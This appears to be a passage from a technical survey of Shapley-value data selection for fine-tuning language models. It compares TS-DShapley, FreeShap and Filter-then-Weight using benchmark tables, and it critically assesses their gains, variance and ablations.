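Fine-tuning sets are often small enough for ordinary Shapley values, provided that something faster replaces the language model. Schoch, Mishra and Ji (2023), in *Data Selection for Fine-tuning Large Language Models Using Transferred Shapley Values*, replace it with a linear classifier. Their method, TS-DShapley, has four steps:

1. Run each training text through the pretrained language model, take the features from its second-to-last layer and compress them to 32 numbers.
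2. Draw random subsets of the training data, remove their members one at a time in random order, and record how the linear classifier's accuracy changes. Average the results over many subsets.
3. Delete the lowest-valued examples one by one, retrain the classifier each time, and find the point where it does best on the reference set.
4. Fine-tune the language model on the examples that remain at that point.

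The subsets held at most 2% to 15% of the training data. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over five trials, for RoBERTa-base (125 million parameters) and DistilBERT (66 million). SST-2 tests sentiment classification, QQP tests whether two questions mean the same thing, and RTE tests whether one sentence follows from another.

| Fine-tuned model | Training data | SST-2 | QQP | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
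| RoBERTa | All | 95.0 | 91.7 | 78.8 |
| RoBERTa | Random deletion | 94.7 | 91.7 | 68.4 |
| RoBERTa | KNN-Shapley | 94.6 | 91.6 | 78.1 |
| RoBERTa | TS-DShapley | 95.3 | 91.9 | 80.1 |
| RoBERTa | TS-DShapley with DistilBERT's features | 95.1 | 90.6 | 76.2 |
| DistilBERT | All | 90.8 | 90.5 | 61.8 |
| DistilBERT | Random deletion | 91.1 | 90.5 | 58.9 |
| DistilBERT | KNN-Shapley | 91.1 | 90.5 | 62.2 |
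| DistilBERT | TS-DShapley | 91.5 | 90.7 | 65.2 |
| DistilBERT | TS-DShapley with RoBERTa's features | 90.6 | 90.3 | 62.3 |

TS-DShapley came first in every column for both models, but outside RTE it gained at most 0.7 points over using all the data. RTE has only 277 public validation examples, and on a set of that size RoBERTa's gain of 1.3 points would mean three or four more correct answers. The very low figure for random deletion may come from failed training runs, since two runs near chance and three normal ones would produce it.

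The rows with borrowed features suggest that valuing data with a small model and training a large one on the result is risky. With DistilBERT's features, RoBERTa did worse on two of the three tasks than it did with no data deleted. Schoch and colleagues also tried GloVe, an older set of word features, on both models. Only four of the 12 combinations with borrowed features did better than training on the full dataset.

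FreeShap, the method of *Helpful or Harmful Data?* (2024), keeps more of the language model. It assumes that fine-tuning changes the parameters so little that the outputs change almost linearly with them. Under that assumption, the similarity of two texts is the dot product of the gradients of the model's output $f$, known as the neural tangent kernel, and a formula replaces the fine-tuning:

$$K(x, x') = \nabla f(x) \cdot \nabla f(x'), \qquad \hat y_S(x) = K(x, S)\,K(S, S)^{-1}\,y_S$$

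Here $y_S$ contains the labels of subset $S$, and $\hat y_S(x)$ is the prediction for a new text $x$. The kernel needs to be computed only once, on a graphics processor. Each subset then requires only solving a linear system, which an ordinary processor can do, so Monte Carlo sampling becomes practical. Since $K(S,S)$ compares the training texts with each other, the predictions also reflect duplicates, which first-order In-Run values do not account for within a batch.

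*Helpful or Harmful Data?* compares two kernels for FreeShap by checking how closely the values from each match Monte Carlo values from BERT, fine-tuned with the first eight of its 12 layers frozen to save time. Across four datasets, the standard kernel gave a closer match overall than a kernel designed for updates that use only the sign of each gradient. FreeShap suits fine-tuning sets with thousands of examples, but not pretraining collections, because the kernel has an entry for every pair of texts. A collection of 320,000 texts would need about 100 billion entries.

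### Selecting and weighting at every step

TS-DShapley and FreeShap both fix the values before fine-tuning begins. Filter-then-Weight, by Wang, Baghershahi and colleagues, chooses new weights at every step, using the gradient matching described earlier. Its weights aren't Shapley values, although an appendix derives the Shapley values of weighted examples for comparison.

At each step, the method receives four times as many candidates as it will train on. The first stage filters them by picking the candidate whose gradient has the largest dot product with the reference gradient, subtracting that candidate's gradient from the reference gradient, and repeating with the remainder. Suppose there is room for two examples from the batch with $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. After the filter picks $a$, the remainder is $(0, 1)$, so $b$, which is a copy of $a$, scores 0 and $c$ scores 1.

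The second stage solves the gradient-matching problem for the weights of the selected examples, with $\tilde g_{\text{ref}}$, the reference gradient adjusted for the optimizer, in place of $g_{\text{ref}}$. Adam takes smaller steps for parameters whose gradients have been large. Wang, Baghershahi and colleagues approximate this by multiplying each parameter's gradient by a factor from the previous step,

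$$D = \frac{1-\beta_1}{(1-\beta_1^t)\,(\sqrt{\hat v_{t-1}} + \epsilon)}, \qquad \tilde g_{\text{ref}} = D \odot g_{\text{ref}}$$

where $\hat v_{t-1}$ is a running average of the parameter's squared gradients, $\beta_1$ controls the optimizer's momentum, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Applying $D$ to the reference gradient gives the same dot products as applying it to every candidate. If past gradients were ten times larger for the first parameter than for the second, $c$ would score ten times as much as $a$, although plain gradient descent ranks them equally. (Strictly, the factor also belongs in the dot products between training gradients, which the weights depend on too, but the algorithm leaves it out there.)

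Wang, Baghershahi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B (about 1 billion parameters) and Qwen3-0.6B (about 0.6 billion) on 5% of a set of roughly 270,000 instructions with answers. They used LoRA, a technique that trains only small matrices added to the model. The target tasks were MMLU (multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects) and TyDiQA (questions in 11 languages). The table gives the scores at the end of training, with the standard deviation over random seeds.

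| Model and test | Before fine-tuning | Full data | LESS | GREATS | GRAD-MATCH | Filter-then-Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MMLU | 28.1 | 28.7 ± 0.6 | 29.7 ± 1.3 | 29.6 ± 0.4 | 28.8 ± 0.6 | 30.9 ± 0.0 |
| Qwen, MMLU | 45.9 | 46.6 ± 0.1 | 46.0 ± 0.4 | 46.1 ± 0.4 | 45.0 ± 0.7 | 46.2 ± 0.7 |
| Llama, TyDiQA | 12.7 | 38.7 ± 1.4 | 46.9 ± 0.9 | 47.2 ± 1.1 | 44.2 ± 0.9 | 48.7 ± 2.7 |
| Qwen, TyDiQA | 20.9 | 41.1 ± 0.6 | 43.6 ± 0.3 | 42.7 ± 0.9 | 43.1 ± 1.1 | 44.8 ± 1.0 |

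LESS ranks examples by gradient similarity, adjusted for the Adam optimizer. GREATS picks examples one at a time, taking into account those already chosen, and weights them equally. GRAD-MATCH matches gradients as Filter-then-Weight does, but recalculates the weights after every pick.

Selection clearly helped on TyDiQA, where every method beat training on the full data. Filter-then-Weight led the next best method by only 1.2 to 1.5 points, which is about the size of its own variation between seeds or less. On MMLU, the Llama model stayed close to the 25% that guessing would give, and the Qwen model did best when trained on the full data.

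Gradient matching showed no general advantage over simple similarity in these results, since GRAD-MATCH scored below LESS in all four rows. The TracIn baseline, which ranks the candidates at each step by their first-order In-Run values, is much simpler than Filter-then-Weight but came within 2 points of it on TyDiQA with Llama, scoring 47.0.

It is also unclear whether the weights helped. Wang, Baghershahi and colleagues credit them with the difference between the full method and a version without weights, but that version also ranked candidates individually instead of using the step-by-step filter. When both versions ranked candidates individually, adding weights raised the best score during training from 47.2 to 48.7 but lowered the final score from 46.9 to 45.1. To isolate the effect of the weights, they would have needed to test the step-by-step filter with equal weights. It is clearer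 that allowing negative weights made training diverge and that weights based on unadjusted gradients varied widely between seeds.

Selection didn't save time either. A step took 6.5 seconds, compared with 5.8 seconds for training on all the candidates, because the method computes a gradient for every candidate, including those it rejects. The 5% budget includes only the examples used in the updates.

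### Target tasks and model size

Filter-then-Weight is the only one of these methods tested with a reference set that represented a different task from the training data. In the pretraining experiment, the reference texts came from the Pile itself, so the result concerns removing bad text rather than steering a model towards a new task. The mathematical text was used only to observe the values, and nobody trained a model on the texts that received high values with it as the reference.

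Each Filter-then-Weight step estimates the reference gradient from 16 reference examples for Llama and eight for Qwen. The published ablations vary the filter, the weights and the compression of the gradients, but not the reference set. Like the adaptation studies, they don't include a model fine-tuned on the reference examples. That comparison could matter on TyDiQA, where ordinary fine-tuning tripled Llama's score. Much of that gain may come from learning to answer in the expected format, which a few reference examples might teach directly.

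Computing values during training also requires having the reference set before training starts. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) calls this a key limitation of In-Run Data Shapley, for instance when a model learns from live data. Values could be computed later from copies of the model saved at different stages of training, but Wang, Mittal and colleagues caution that the result can depend heavily on which copies are used.

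The largest language model in any of these Shapley experiments is Llama-2-7B, which was used to test NASH with FreeShap values. The pretraining experiments with In-Run values use models of up to 410 million parameters. Wang, Baghershahi and colleagues cite another 2026 method, OPUS, that takes the optimizer into account when selecting pretraining data at each step. It scores examples individually, so it doesn't account for overlap between the texts it selects together.
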